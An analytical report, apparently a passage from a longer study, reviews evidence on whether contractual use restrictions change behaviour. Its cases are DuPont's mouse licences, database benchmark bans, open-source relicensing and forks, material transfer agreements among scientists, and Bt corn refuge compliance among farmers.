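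Very few institutions signed. Some scientists shared mice informally, against their universities' advice. In 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory, the largest non-profit supplier of research mice, announced that it would distribute Onco mice without a licence. The laboratory did not supply Cre-lox mice. The NIH negotiated an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox in 1998 and another on Onco mice in 1999. Academic scientists could now obtain either kind with a simple licence, without royalties or reach-through rights, and the Jackson Laboratory began to distribute Cre-lox mice too. Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* that hundreds of scientists could finally use Cre-lox "without looking over their shoulders".

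In *Of Mice and Academics*, a 2009 working paper that a journal published in revised form in 2016, Murray, Aghion and colleagues studied what followed. Scientists who create a new strain of mouse publish a paper describing it, and later users normally cite that paper, so citations are a rough record of use. The sample contains 2,171 such papers, including 28 on Cre-lox mice and 102 on Onco mice. The controls are 1,895 papers on knock-out mice, which have a gene deleted, and 146 on mice with natural mutations. The University of Utah held a patent on the knock-out method but never enforced it against researchers, so access to those mice did not change.

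The statistical model, slightly simplified, is

expected citations(j, t) = exp[γ(j) + β(t) + δ(age) + Ψ × post(j, t)]

where j is a paper and t is a year. The first three terms allow for how often scientists cite that paper in general, how much they cite in that year, and how citations change as a paper ages. The variable post(j, t) equals 1 for Cre-lox and Onco papers from the second year after the relevant agreement, because new research takes time to appear in print. (A separate term, left out here, covers the time before that.) The estimate of Ψ is 0.264, and exp(0.264) is 1.30, so the agreements raised citations by 30 per cent relative to the controls. The increase was 22 per cent in the first three years and 43 per cent after that.

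The table divides the increase according to whether the citing author, institution, journal or keyword was new to that mouse.

| What the citations were sorted by | New to the mouse | Already linked to the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13%, not significant |
| Institution | +27% | +13%, weakly significant |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |
| Keyword | +26% | −7%, not significant |

Most of the growth came from newcomers and new topics. The laboratories that already had the mice changed much less, so the earlier terms had mainly kept people from starting work with them. A study limited to people who had signed DuPont's licence would have missed almost all of this effect.

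The size of the effect remains uncertain. The NIH acted after years of complaints from scientists, so the agreements were not random, although Murray and colleagues argue that their timing was a surprise. Citations to the restricted mice show no significant rise before the agreements, but the affected group has only 130 papers, so a modest rise could have gone unnoticed. Some scientists may also have switched from knock-out mice to the newly available kinds, in which case part of the 30 per cent would not be additional research. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a summary of the published article, reports no apparent fall in the creation of new Cre-lox and Onco mice, so freer access does not seem to have discouraged inventors.

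It is harder to say how much of the effect was due to contract terms. DuPont's demands rested on patents, which bind people who have signed nothing, and the Cre-lox agreement also made the mice much easier to obtain. A clause with no patent behind it, attached to something users can already download, might have a much smaller effect. Scientists' accounts of delay and refusal also suggest that access to materials matters. *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* (Cohen and Walsh, 2008) found that patents seldom exclude academics, and that secrecy or withheld materials do so more often.

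Comparing the two kinds of mice provides a rough check, since only the Onco mice were available from the Jackson Laboratory before the agreements. Citations rose by 47 per cent for Cre-lox and 27 per cent for Onco, a difference that could easily be chance. The breakdown by type of research is more informative. For Cre-lox mice, citations rose by 120 per cent in basic research journals but did not change in applied ones. For Onco mice, citations rose by 57 per cent in applied journals, with no significant change in basic ones.

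Murray and colleagues attribute the contrast to the earlier difference in access. Basic researchers could already get Onco mice, and many apparently used them without worrying about DuPont's terms. Applied researchers, who were closer to a product and therefore more likely to be sued, seem to have stayed away until the terms changed. With Cre-lox, limited supply had held back basic researchers as well. If this reading is right, terms without control over supply mainly deterred the users who risked the most in a lawsuit. This conclusion is tentative because it depends on only 28 Cre-lox papers.

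### The ban on publishing database benchmarks

Database companies have restricted the publication of speed tests of their products. In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, created one of the earliest database benchmarks (a standard set of tasks for comparing speed), and Oracle's product did badly. DeWitt recalls that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned DeWitt's head of department to demand that DeWitt be fired. His account comes from a talk cited in *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database*, a guide to such restrictions by the software company Cube. Oracle then added a licence clause, the current version of which forbids users to "disclose results of any Program benchmark tests without Oracle's prior written consent".

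Other companies copied what became known as the DeWitt clause, including Microsoft and Sybase by 2003 (Moran, *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause*, 2003). Researchers responded by hiding the names of the products they tested. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) calls the clause a primary reason why papers use labels such as "DBMS-X" instead of product names, and why many benchmarks are never published. Databricks was advertising its own database's speed at the time, so it had an interest in criticising the clause, but anyone can see the anonymous labels in the papers.

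Removing the name may not comply with Oracle's terms, which cover the results of any benchmark test and make no exception for anonymous ones. But an anonymous result does Oracle little damage, and to enforce the terms Oracle would first have to prove which product the result described. Researchers can therefore still publish and Oracle avoids embarrassment, but buyers don't learn which database is faster.

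Many researchers have also published benchmarks that name the products. Taipalus (2023), in *Database management system performance comparisons*, reviewed 117 studies published between 2000 and March 2022 that compared named products, including Oracle Database and Microsoft's SQL Server. Some of these researchers may have obtained the vendors' consent, which the review did not examine. The review also excluded studies that disguised the products, so it can't show what share of researchers disguised them.

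Only one of the 117 studies appeared at a leading database venue such as the SIGMOD or VLDB conferences. Perhaps prominent researchers are more careful about licence terms, or have closer ties to the companies. A simpler explanation is that the studies were too weak for those venues. In 60 per cent of the studies, the researchers did not disclose the queries they used to measure speed, so nobody can replicate the results.

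The evidence on the DeWitt clause is therefore much weaker than the evidence on genes and mice. It shows that the clause changed how some researchers report their results, but not how many benchmarks it prevented. A better test became possible in November 2021, when Databricks and its rival Snowflake both dropped their bans after Snowflake disputed Databricks's claim to be 2.7 times as fast. Databricks's new clause requires anyone who publishes a benchmark of its service to explain how to replicate it and to let Databricks benchmark their products in return. Researchers could count published benchmarks of the two services before and after that month, with Oracle and SQL Server as controls. Taipalus's search ended only four months later, too soon to show a change.

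### Relicensing and forks

When a supplier adds a restriction to open-source software, the old licence still covers the versions already released. Users therefore have a further option, because anyone may copy the last version under that licence and develop it separately as a rival product, called a fork. This makes substitution unusually easy to observe.

In January 2021 the company Elastic changed the licence of Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine that had been free for any use. Users could now choose between a licence that forbade them to offer the program to others as a hosted service and one that allowed this only if they published the source code of the entire service. Amazon, which sold Elasticsearch as a hosted service, announced a fork within days and later named it OpenSearch. With the fork, Amazon could obey the new terms and still sell hosted search to the same customers.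 The restriction succeeded if measured by compliance, but it did not end the activity it was aimed at.

Two other license changes had similar results. In August 2023 HashiCorp barred companies from using new versions of Terraform, its tool for setting up cloud computing systems, in products that competed with its own. Firms that had built their businesses on Terraform created a fork called OpenTofu. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, adopted it the next month. In March 2024 Redis restricted hosted services based on its fast data store, also called Redis. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced a fork, Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Several experienced Redis developers who worked for other companies moved to Valkey.

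Two of the three suppliers, Elastic in 2024 and Redis in 2025, added the option of an open-source licence that permits hosted services, provided that anyone who modifies the program publishes the changes. By then OpenSearch and Valkey had their own developers and users, and both projects continued.

These cases have no control group, and people remember them because the forks were large. The databases MongoDB and CockroachDB, which Cube also lists under restrictive licences, did not prompt rivals on the same scale. A fork needs people who can maintain it and companies willing to pay them. Where a restriction threatened the business of a company as large as Amazon, both were available almost at once. A small firm that disliked the new terms had to accept them, find another product or wait for someone else to start a fork.

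### Users who don't appear in the records

Scientific papers, diagnostic tests and software forks are public, and the people behind them can be identified. A company that secretly used Celera's data in an internal project would not appear in Williams's records, and citation counts do not distinguish a scientist who borrowed an Onco mouse without a licence from any other user. The studies therefore measure how restrictions affect people who work openly, usually for an employer with lawyers. These people did respond, often by choosing an alternative or not starting the work.

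Someone who wants to identify an anonymous patient has no plan to publish, so is less likely to be detected, and may not care what an employer's lawyers think. The fall of 20 to 30 per cent in work on Celera's genes therefore does not show how much misuse a similar clause would prevent. Nearly all of the lost work was harmless, so its loss is a drawback of the restriction for a supplier whose aim is to prevent harm.

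## Surveys of scientists who work under material transfer agreements

Surveys can reveal conduct that leaves no trace in papers or patents. Biologists are useful to survey because they often send each other cell lines, mice and pieces of DNA, usually free of charge, and most American universities want a material transfer agreement (MTA) to cover each shipment.

### What the agreements forbid and who signs them

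A typical MTA, like the standard US form, forbids commercial use and passing the material on. Some also confine the material to one purpose, such as research on a particular disease. In *Use and Misuse of Material Transfer Agreements*, Bubela, Guebert and Mishra (2015) describe such limits as common. They object more to reach-through terms like those in DuPont's mouse licences, which they consider almost impossible to enforce.

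Scientists rarely sign MTAs. AUTM, an association of university technology managers, surveyed institutions for its *2011 Material Transfer Agreement Survey Report* (2011). Of the 83 that reported who signs, only one let the lead scientist do so. At the others, a senior official in the office that handles patents and licences usually signed. COGR warns that a scientist who signs without authority may become personally responsible for any breach.

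Scientists nonetheless seem to make many of the decisions. Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2007), in *Where Excludability Matters*, asked academic researchers about the material they had most recently requested. Most MTAs involved no negotiation, and a university official took part in only 40 per cent of the negotiations that did occur. For each term the survey listed, fewer than 10 per cent of respondents said they didn't know whether their MTA contained it. Respondents may have been overconfident, but they were probably much better informed than software buyers who never open the licence.

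### Materials that travel without an agreement

Walsh and colleagues mailed their questionnaire to 1,125 biomedical researchers in autumn 2004 and received 414 replies, a response rate of 40 per cent after excluding people who were ineligible or could not be reached. Of the most recent requests, 81 per cent succeeded and only 42 per cent led to a demand for an MTA, so at most about half of the materials supplied can have come with one.

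Lei, Juneja and Wright (2009), in *Patents versus patenting*, found even less paperwork among agricultural biologists at the University of Arizona and three University of California campuses. They received 93 replies in 2005, 85 of them usable, for a response rate of 25 per cent. Universities had made MTAs standard policy for transfers to other academics, but formal agreements covered only 21 per cent of the materials that respondents had sent to academic colleagues in the previous five years, and two-thirds of the senders used no MTAs.

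The best-known figure comes from a larger survey of US life scientists in 2013. Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell (2014) report in *Codifying Collegiality* that about a third of respondents ignored the requirements of MTAs. They asked respondents how often they had shared data or materials without an MTA even though they knew they needed one, so the figure does not measure breach of contract in general. Of the 2,853 eligible scientists, 1,165 (41 per cent) returned the survey, and 993 answered this question.

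Five per cent of respondents always skipped the MTA, 19 per cent sometimes did, 10 per cent rarely did and 57 per cent never did. The remaining 9 per cent didn't know their university's policy. So 34 per cent had knowingly skipped an MTA at least once, or 43 per cent including those who didn't know the policy.

Scientists who skipped an MTA broke a university rule about paperwork. Among them, 85 per cent gave the time it takes as an important reason, and 48 per cent said they were opposed to MTA restrictions on principle. Skipping the MTA doesn't breach its use restrictions, because the recipient never agrees to any. The share of scientists who skip MTAs therefore measures how often users receive materials without agreeing to restrictions, not how often they disobey restrictions they have accepted.

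The survey's findings on sanctions concern colleagues who refused to share. Only 4 per cent of respondents had complained about such a colleague to a funder, journal or professional association, and 17 per cent had stopped collaborating with one. Pham-Kanter and colleagues give no figures on what happened to people who skipped an MTA.

Compliance with journals' rules was much higher. When a journal required authors to post their data online, 89 per cent said they always did. A journal can hold back a paper until the data arrive, and most scientists approve of sharing data anyway. An MTA, by contrast, delays work the scientist already wants to do, mainly to protect the university's interests.

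### Delays and abandoned projects

Estimates of the delay depend on who is asked. In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, 11 per cent of requests led to an MTA negotiation that lasted more than a month, and 8 per cent of researchers had to stop work for more than a month during a negotiation. Lei and colleagues report a typical wait of four months for material from another university and six months from a company. University managers were more positive, telling AUTM that 71 per cent of agreements for materials from non-profit institutions took less than a month.

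Lei and colleagues asked about a five-year period rather than a two-year one, which they think caught more of the slow cases. Managers may also start counting only when the request reaches their desk, whereas scientists count from the first email.

Trouble getting materials sometimes changed the research. Not counting delays, 22 of Lei's respondents described 53 such cases. They switched to an equivalent material in 14 cases and to a worse one in 20. In another 14 they never started the research, and in five they abandoned it.

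It is less clear that MTAs were the cause. Lei and colleagues investigated 17 cases through interviews and found only one in which a rival scientist had held the material back. In most of the others, a university, company or government was protecting its financial or legal interests. Walsh and colleagues found that scientists refused more requests when they had more competitors or when requests burdened their laboratory more. In their data, requests were more likely to succeed when the supplier demanded an MTA, probably because people who intend to refuse don't bother with a contract.

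Some suppliers have largely removed the delay. Addgene, a non-profit repository, distributes plasmids (small rings of DNA) on behalf of the laboratories that made them. Scientists who order from Addgene can't skip the agreement, because it holds the material and sends nothing until the recipient's institution has signed a standard MTA that nobody may edit. The process takes two days on average, according to *Provenance and risk in transfer of biological materials* (Nielsen, Bubela and colleagues, 2018), which was co-written by someone who worked at Addgene. Addgene records where each plasmid went, but those records don't show what the recipient did with it.

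### What stands behind the signature

Scientists expect few consequences if they infringe somebody's rights. Only 5 per cent of Walsh's respondents regularly checked whether a patent covered the materials or knowledge they used, and 77 of Lei's 85 had not checked in five years. Over 80 per cent of Lei's respondents declined to agree that academics are exempt from patent claims, so ignorance of the law doesn't explain the failure to check. One told the interviewers that "even if I broke the law, nothing would happen to me". The same scientist said of negotiations between universities and companies that "They fought it out and gave me an agreement, and I signed it."

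University offices are in a poor position to prove such scientists wrong. In 2008, 78 per cent of the institutions in AUTM's survey had no more than two full-time staff working on MTAs. The ranges reported imply that 80 institutions together signed at least 10,000 agreements that year for incoming materials alone. Twenty-three of 79 institutions did not track how many agreements with non-profit providers they had started and then dropped. Offices that don't track this are unlikely to know what became of the materials.

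Very few disputes reach court. Bubela and colleagues searched American, British and European legal databases and found 24 sets of litigation that mentioned an MTA, only four of which involved a direct claim that someone had breached one. The search would have missed disputes settled before anyone sued, but 24 is tiny compared with the number of transfers. Bubela and colleagues suggest that either MTAs are so well drafted and monitored that they prevent disputes, or universities lack the staff to enforce them and the materials are seldom worth a lawsuit. They favour the second explanation, and the staffing figures support it. It may also be that few recipients wanted to do anything the terms forbade.

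One of the rare lawsuits concerned a cancer treatment. In December 2003, St. Jude Children's Research Hospital and the University of Pennsylvania signed an MTA that gave Carl June, a researcher at Penn, access to a genetic construct from Dario Campana's laboratory at St. Jude (*Penn sues St. Jude in cancer treatment controversy*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2013). Such constructs reprogram a patient's own immune cells to attack blood cancer. Bubela and colleagues attribute the dispute to a failure to update the agreement's definition of a modified version of the material when the work moved from the laboratory to treating patients.

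In July 2012, St. Jude sued Penn for breach after June had published articles on the treatment and disclosed in a footnote that he had applied for a patent, according to Law360's *Novartis to pay $12.3M royalties*. Penn replied that it had already ended the agreement. It also argued that its constructs differed from St. Jude's, as BioCentury's *Juno Therapeutics Inc, Novartis, St. Jude Children’s Research Hospital, University of Pennsylvania* reports. The two sides then fought over a patent that St. Jude had obtained. By the time they settled in April 2015, each had licensed its technology to a company. Penn's licensee, Novartis, agreed to pay St. Jude's licensee, Juno, $12.25 million upfront plus later royalties, and Juno was to share some of the money with St. Jude.

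Penn and Novartis continued the use that St. Jude objected to despite the lawsuit, and their treatment won US approval in August 2017, as Penn Medicine notes. St. Jude was paid in the settlement, but the patent was also at issue by then, so the payment doesn't show what the MTA alone was worth. The disputed work was also unusually visible, because June published it.

A criminal case shows how scientists may not know about a restriction that is meant to bind them. Prosecutors charged a University of Pittsburgh researcher with mail fraud for ordering microbes through the university's account and giving them to a colleague at an institution the supplier had not approved. The supplier's MTA prohibited such transfers. The court dismissed the charge in 2008, partly because the indictment didn't allege that either man "even knew about the transfer restriction".

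An employer has more leverage than a distant supplier. The State University of New York tried to dismiss an employee who had set up a company to sell and ship the university's mice, charged the shipping to a grant and ignored the university's MTA rules. The judge reduced the penalty to a suspension because the employee had not meant to profit personally and administrators had known about the arrangement. A suspension is still a heavier personal penalty than most scientists seem to expect.

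### Do MTAs change use or only slow it down?

There is good evidence that MTAs slow the exchange of materials. The three surveys of scientists don't test whether MTAs also change how the materials are used, because none reports how many recipients did something their MTA prohibited. The mouse study found that research expanded after DuPont eased its terms, which suggests that restrictions can affect use, although those terms rested on patents.

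University lawyers and licensing officers seem unlikely to keep scientists within the terms of MTAs in everyday research. Many scientists bypass their offices, and the offices' advice may not change much. Walsh and colleagues found that 5.9 per cent of researchers whose institution had told them to be careful about patents regularly checked for patents, against 4.5 per cent of those who had received no such notice, a difference that could easily be chance. This comparison concerns patents rather than MTAs, but it is the nearest thing to a test of whether a university's instructions change what scientists do in the laboratory.

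The offices do influence what the agreements contain, often by weakening the restrictions that providers seek to place on their universities' scientists. In AUTM's survey, 79 per cent of institutions rarely or never let a provider approve or revise their scientists' publications, and 86 per cent rarely or never let a provider own those scientists' inventions.

Use restrictions are more likely to have a quiet influence once research becomes commercial. In Lei's survey, scientists with patents used formal agreements for 34 per cent of the materials they provided, compared with 12 per cent for other scientists. In 18 of the lawsuits that Bubela and colleagues found, the MTA was evidence in a larger dispute, for example over who owned an invention. A company about to spend millions on a drug has good reason to ask where the cells came from, so a ban on commercial use probably has some effect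 at that point. The ban would have no effect on a recipient who never seeks an investor or a patent.

In 2018, *Opening options for material transfer* introduced the OpenMTA, a standard agreement that relaxes the usual limits on commercial use and on passing materials to others. This may make a better test possible, because researchers could compare what happens to similar plasmids under the old and new terms.

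### What scientists will admit, and how old the answers are

Even anonymous respondents tend to flatter themselves. Walsh's respondents said that other academics had failed to supply 18 per cent of the materials they requested, but reported failing to meet only 6 per cent of the requests they received from academics. Some of this gap may be unintentional, since a scientist who never gets round to answering a request may not think of that as a refusal.

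Skipping an MTA seems to carry less shame. Lei's respondents reported more informal transfers as senders, when the paperwork was their own responsibility, than as recipients. Pham-Kanter and colleagues also collected questionnaires with no identifying marks. Their figure of 34 per cent is probably too low, but perhaps not by much. A scientist who had secretly used a research-only cell line in a product would have far more to hide, and a survey that asked about it would probably miss most cases.

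All these surveys are more than a decade old, and newer work mostly concerns delay. In a 2020 UK survey, *The Barriers and Motivators to Using Human Tissues for Research*, 88 of 149 biomedical researchers rated the time spent on MTAs and contracts as a high or significant barrier to getting samples. Stem-cell researchers interviewed for *From consent to participatory governance* called the procedure a "painful process". One preferred not to share patients' cells at all for fear of losing control over their use, and so evidently didn't trust a contract to keep it. In *Benefit sharing in genomic and biobanking research in Uganda*, a member of a Ugandan ethics committee had heard of foreign researchers who stopped being reachable once they had the samples.

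*Continuous research monitoring improves the quality of research conduct and compliance* describes the most recent direct check, in which monitors visited research trainees' projects between 2017 and 2019. At the first visit, none of the projects that planned to ship biological samples had the MTA they needed. The projects were only starting then, so the trainees may still have had time to get one before shipping. Compliance with the rules on regulatory documents in general rose from 43 per cent at the first visit to 77 per cent later, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the monitoring.

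## Surveys and inspections of farmers who grow insect-resistant corn

Surveys of scientists leave it uncertain how well their answers match their conduct. North American corn farmers' answers can be partly checked. A use restriction limits how much of their land these farmers may plant with insect-resistant corn, and seed companies have both asked them whether they obey it and inspected their fields.

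### The refuge rule and who enforces it

Bt corn carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and makes a toxin that kills some of the caterpillars or rootworms that eat it. A few insects survive, and if they mate with each other, they pass on their resistance and the toxin eventually stops working. To delay this, farmers plant ordinary corn on part of their land, called a refuge, where insects that the toxin would kill can live and breed.

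Suppose, for illustration, that 10 resistant insects emerge from a Bt field and 1,000 ordinary ones from a nearby refuge. If they mate at random, a resistant insect has less than a 1 per cent chance of mating with another resistant one. Nearly all the offspring of resistant insects therefore inherit resistance from only one parent, and a high enough dose of the toxin still kills most of them.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates the toxin as a pesticide, and its conditions bind the seed company. Under EPA's *Bt. Corn Insect Resistance Management Announced for 2000 Growing Season* (2000), companies had to require a refuge of at least 20 per cent, or 50 per cent in areas that also grow cotton. The companies wrote this requirement into the contract that every buyer of Bt seed signs. A Midwestern farmer could therefore plant Bt corn on at most 80 per cent of the farm's corn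 land, and the refuge had to be close enough to the Bt corn for insects from the two areas to meet.

EPA leaves enforcement to the seed companies. In a presentation, EPA (2020) acknowledged that it had not used its traditional compliance mechanisms for these rules. The companies have to educate growers, survey them anonymously and inspect some farms. According to EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants*, a farmer who fails an inspection gets a warning letter and another inspection the next year. A farmer who fails two years in a row can lose access to that company's Bt seed for the following season.

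This makes the seed company a gatekeeper with considerable leverage, since corn farmers normally buy new seed every year. But the company has little immediate reason to use that leverage. Saved seed cost Monsanto sales, and it sued farmers who saved its patented seed. A farmer who skips the refuge, however, buys more Bt seed than the contract allows. A company that cuts off such a farmer loses a good customer, who may switch to a rival because the penalty covers only the company's own products.

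Farmers have a similar conflict of interest. A refuge takes extra work to plant and may suffer more insect damage. The farmer bears these burdens alone, while everyone nearby shares the benefit of keeping insects vulnerable to Bt corn. University of Illinois' *Growing numbers of corn farmers ignoring refuge requirement* reports that over 14 years, farmers in three states who did not plant Bt corn gained $2.4 billion because their neighbours' Bt fields had suppressed the pests.

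An analysis of 12 years of data from 10 Midwestern states found that farmers generally planted more Bt corn than was optimal (AgriNews, 2025). One of the researchers, David Hennessy, said that overusing it "may make sense for each individual" although everyone loses the technology sooner. Some farmers may also overestimate what a refuge costs them. NC State Extension's *Bt Corn and Refuge* describes trials on North Carolina farms in 2022 and 2023 in which corn earworms caused moderate damage but did not reduce yield.

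### How many farmers comply

EPA releases the companies' full compliance reports only in response to freedom-of-information requests. Many of the figures became widely known through the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group. *Planting Trouble*, by its biotechnology director, Gregory Jaffe, compared the companies' telephone survey for 2002 with data from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). His *Complacency on the Farm* (2009) reported the results of the companies' later surveys and farm visits.

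*Bt Corn Farmer Compliance With Insect Resistance Management Requirements* (Buttel, Merrill and colleagues, 2005) is based on university researchers' poll of farmers in two states. The 2011 figure comes from the seed companies' joint committee. The campaign group Beyond Pesticides reported it in an account carried by the news site ENEWSPF (2012).

| Season | Method | Sample | What counted as compliance | Compliance rate |
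|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Companies' telephone survey | 551 growers, most with at least 200 acres of corn | Refuge large enough | 86% |
| 2002 | USDA crop survey | Farms of all sizes in Iowa, Minnesota and Nebraska | Refuge large enough | 81% |
| 2001 or 2003 | University questionnaire | 2,000 farmers each in Minnesota and Wisconsin; 39% and 49% replied | Large enough and correctly laid out | 60–75% |
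| 2004 | Companies' farm visits | 2,130 visits | Large enough and close enough | 95% |
| 2008 | Companies' internet survey | 317 growers | Refuge large enough | 78% |
| 2008 | Companies' farm visits | 1,312 visits | Large enough and close enough | 86% |
| 2011 | Companies' farm visits, aimed at suspected violators | 3,053 visits | Adequate refuge | 59% |

The two results for 2002 differ mainly because they cover different farms. The USDA asked farmers how many acres of corn and of Bt corn they had planted, not whether they complied, and Jaffe calculated from their answers that 19 per cent of Bt farms, almost 10,000, had too small a refuge. Thirteen per cent had none. The companies' survey left out farms with less than 200 acres of corn (100 in the South). In the USDA data, the violation rate on farms below 200 acres was 28 per cent.

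Buttel and colleagues reprint the USDA data for Minnesota by farm size. Among farms with at least 200 acres of corn, 86.5 per cent complied, compared with 75.3 per cent of smaller farms. The figure for the larger farms is almost exactly the companies' national figure, so leaving out small farms could explain most of the gap, even if everyone answered the telephone survey truthfully.

The university polls produced lower compliance rates because they checked more of the contract's rules. In one set of results for Minnesota, 83.7 per cent of farmers had a large enough refuge and 90.6 per cent had laid it out correctly, but only 74.6 per cent followed both rules and a third on insecticides. Most violators had broken just one rule, so a survey that checks a single rule misses many of them. The exact rate is uncertain because Buttel and colleagues put full compliance at 62.2 per cent in Minnesota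 and 72.3 per cent in Wisconsin in their text, but at 74.6 and 74.3 per cent in their table. The planting year also differs, from 2001 in the text to 2003 in the table.

The early farm visits found more compliance than the anonymous surveys did, even though inspectors should catch violations that growers would hide in a survey. In 2004, 95 per cent of farms passed a visit that checked both the size and distance of the refuge, while 91 per cent of growers surveyed by telephone reported a large enough refuge. Company employees, seed dealers and other company agents made the visits, so they were checking on their own customers. Jaffe suspects that they gave farmers the benefit of the doubt. The companies did not disclose how they chose the farms, and the sample was not random.

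Farmers also had little reason to worry about a visit. Going by the USDA figures, Iowa, Minnesota and Nebraska alone had about 50,000 Bt farms in 2002. Two thousand visits a year across the whole country would have reached less than 4 per cent of Bt farms, and a farmer who failed for the first time received only a letter.

In 2011 the companies began checking their sales records for customers who had bought a lot of Bt seed and too little ordinary seed, and inspected more of those farms. The failure rate rose from 15 per cent in 2010 to 41 per cent. ENEWSPF reported this as more than 40 per cent of farmers who planted certain varieties, but the inspections targeted likely violators, so the figure doesn't measure how common violations are among all growers. No-Till Farmer reported that 16 per cent of growers in that year's anonymous survey said they had planted no refuge. The higher failure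 rate does suggest that earlier inspections had missed many violators whom the companies could have found in their own records.

The companies say that the vast majority of growers found out of compliance in 2011 complied in 2012. This is some evidence that a gatekeeper's threat works on people who have been caught and expect another visit, but it is self-reported, and there was no comparison group of violators who received no warning.

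### Why compliance fell

Among growers of corn protected against corn borers, the share who reported a large enough refuge fell from 92 per cent in 2003 to 78 per cent in 2008. The largest drop, from 89 to 80 per cent, came in 2007 and may be partly due to the companies' switch from a telephone survey to an internet one that year. But the pass rate on farm visits also fell, from 96 per cent in 2006 to 86 per cent in 2008.

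Many of the farmers who complied early on may not have been responding to the contract. Bt seed costs more than ordinary seed, and in 2002 it was planted on only 24 per cent of US corn land. A farmer who wanted it for half the farm met the 20 per cent rule automatically. By 2008 Bt corn covered 57 per cent of corn land. Presumably more farmers then wanted to plant it on over 80 per cent of their own land, so complying meant planting less of it than they wanted.

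In the 2002 telephone survey, 86 per cent of growers had a large enough refuge, but only 42 per cent answered "20 per cent" when asked for the minimum size, so at least 44 per cent complied without giving that figure. Some of them may have been Southern growers, for whom the correct answer was 50 per cent, or growers who looked up the rule at planting time, but others probably complied by accident. Nobody measured how much ordinary corn these farmers would have planted without the contract, so the effect of the restriction is unknown.

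Compliance in Canada fell over the same period. Mann (2009), in *Corn pest group urges refuge compliance*, reports a survey of growers in Ontario, Quebec and Manitoba in which overall compliance dropped from 84.5 per cent in 2003 to 67.8 per cent in 2007. Audits by the Canadian Food Inspection Agency show a similar change. The share of growers who planted some refuge rose slightly between 2005 and 2008, from 91 to 93 per cent, but the share whose refuge was large enough fell from 94 to 82 per cent. (The 94 per cent presumably counts only growers who had a refuge.)

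A government crop specialist in Ontario suggested that high corn prices had drawn in farmers who were unfamiliar with the rules. Monsanto did about 200 audits a year in Canada. Its policy was to refuse to sell to farmers who failed twice, but as of 2009 it had never refused a farmer there.

The lowest rates come from the American South, where growers had to plant larger refuges. EPA (2018) reviews insect resistance and gives the companies' survey results for the region.

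| Southern growers | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuge large enough | 42% | 46% | 34% | 7% | 19% |
| Refuge too small | 26% | 25% | 25% | 47% | 55% |
| No refuge | 32% | 29% | 41% | 46% | 26% |
| Growers surveyed | 122 | 95 | 95 | 48 | 105 |

The samples are small, especially in 2016, but even the best year is far below the 68 to 73 per cent that EPA gives for the northern Corn Belt. Part of the problem was that growers couldn't get the varieties they wanted without the Bt toxin. More information doesn't seem to help, since in surveys of North Carolina growers in 2014 and 2016, telling them that refuges are important did not increase their intention to plant one.

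Compliance with a similar rule for Bt maize appears to be much higher in Spain and Portugal. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed the figures for 2023 in its *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report*. Of 250 Spanish farmers surveyed, 191 had planted a refuge, 50 said they were exempt because they grew less than five hectares of Bt maize, and nine had broken the rule. By their own reports, then, 95.5 per cent of the farmers who needed a refuge had planted one. In Portugal, government inspectors visited 14 farms and found full compliance. Unlike the American inspectors, they weren't selling seed to the farmers, but 14 farms is a very small sample.

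Some countries rely on voluntary action instead. *Governing evolution*, a study of Bt crops in four countries, concludes that mandatory resistance management appears more effective. Countries differ in their pests, crops and farms as well as their rules, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of a contract.

### How far violations caused insect resistance

By 2018 researchers had reported resistance to Bt corn in four moth species whose caterpillars attack US corn. In Maryland, caterpillars damaged about 6 per cent of ears on one type of Bt sweet corn in 1996 and more than 85 per cent in 2016. EPA notes that academic scientists, rather than the companies responsible for monitoring, detected the resistance in three of the four species.

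EPA considers poor refuge compliance one of about a dozen factors that probably speed up resistance. Several of the others would have been present even if every farmer had complied. No Bt toxin on the market killed corn earworms reliably enough to count as a high dose, so insects with only one resistant parent were more likely to survive. The companies also put the same toxins into cotton, which exposed successive generations of earworms to them in a single season. The South had both the worst compliance and the worst biological conditions, so their effects are hard to separate. The western bean cutworm also became resistant, although farmers had no resistance management plan to follow for it.

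Iowa State University entomologists reported in 2011 that rootworms in the field had become resistant to a Bt toxin. The problem was worst where farmers had grown the same kind of Bt corn for three years in a row, and the researchers suggested that too few refuges may have contributed. EFSA's *Assessment of the 2021 post‐market environmental monitoring report* cites a review of the research and states that low compliance contributed to several cases of resistance in moths. It says only that insufficient refuges "might" have contributed to the first case of resistance in European corn borers, found in Canada in 2018.

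Violations probably made resistance develop sooner in some places, but no study in this literature shows how much sooner. EPA still considers refuges largely successful in delaying resistance overall. The harm from breaking this restriction is unusually easy to investigate because researchers can collect the insects and test them for resistance, although they can't trace a resistant population to the particular farmers who caused it.

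### Seed with the refuge mixed in

The companies made the farmer's choice largely irrelevant by mixing ordinary seed with Bt seed in the same bag, so that anyone who plants the bag plants a refuge. One product, sold from 2011, contained 10 per cent ordinary seed, and another, sold widely from 2012, contained 5 per cent. EPA describes compliance with these products as "assured".

Farmers adopted the mixture quickly, and 50 per cent of growers in the companies' 2012 survey had planted it. That year the share of growers with no refuge fell from 16 per cent to less than 10 per cent. No-Till Farmer reports the fall as evidence that the compliance programme was succeeding, but some of it probably came from the mixture itself, since a grower who plants it is almost certain to have a refuge, or from the survey covering mixed products for the first time, rather than from farmers becoming more willing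 to comply.

About 80 per cent of the Illinois growers polled in early 2011 were willing to plant a seed mixture containing 2 to 5 per cent ordinary seed, but only 53 per cent would accept 6 to 10 per cent. The companies could offer the smaller refuge of ordinary seed in corn that produces several toxins, because an insect resistant to one toxin may still die from another.

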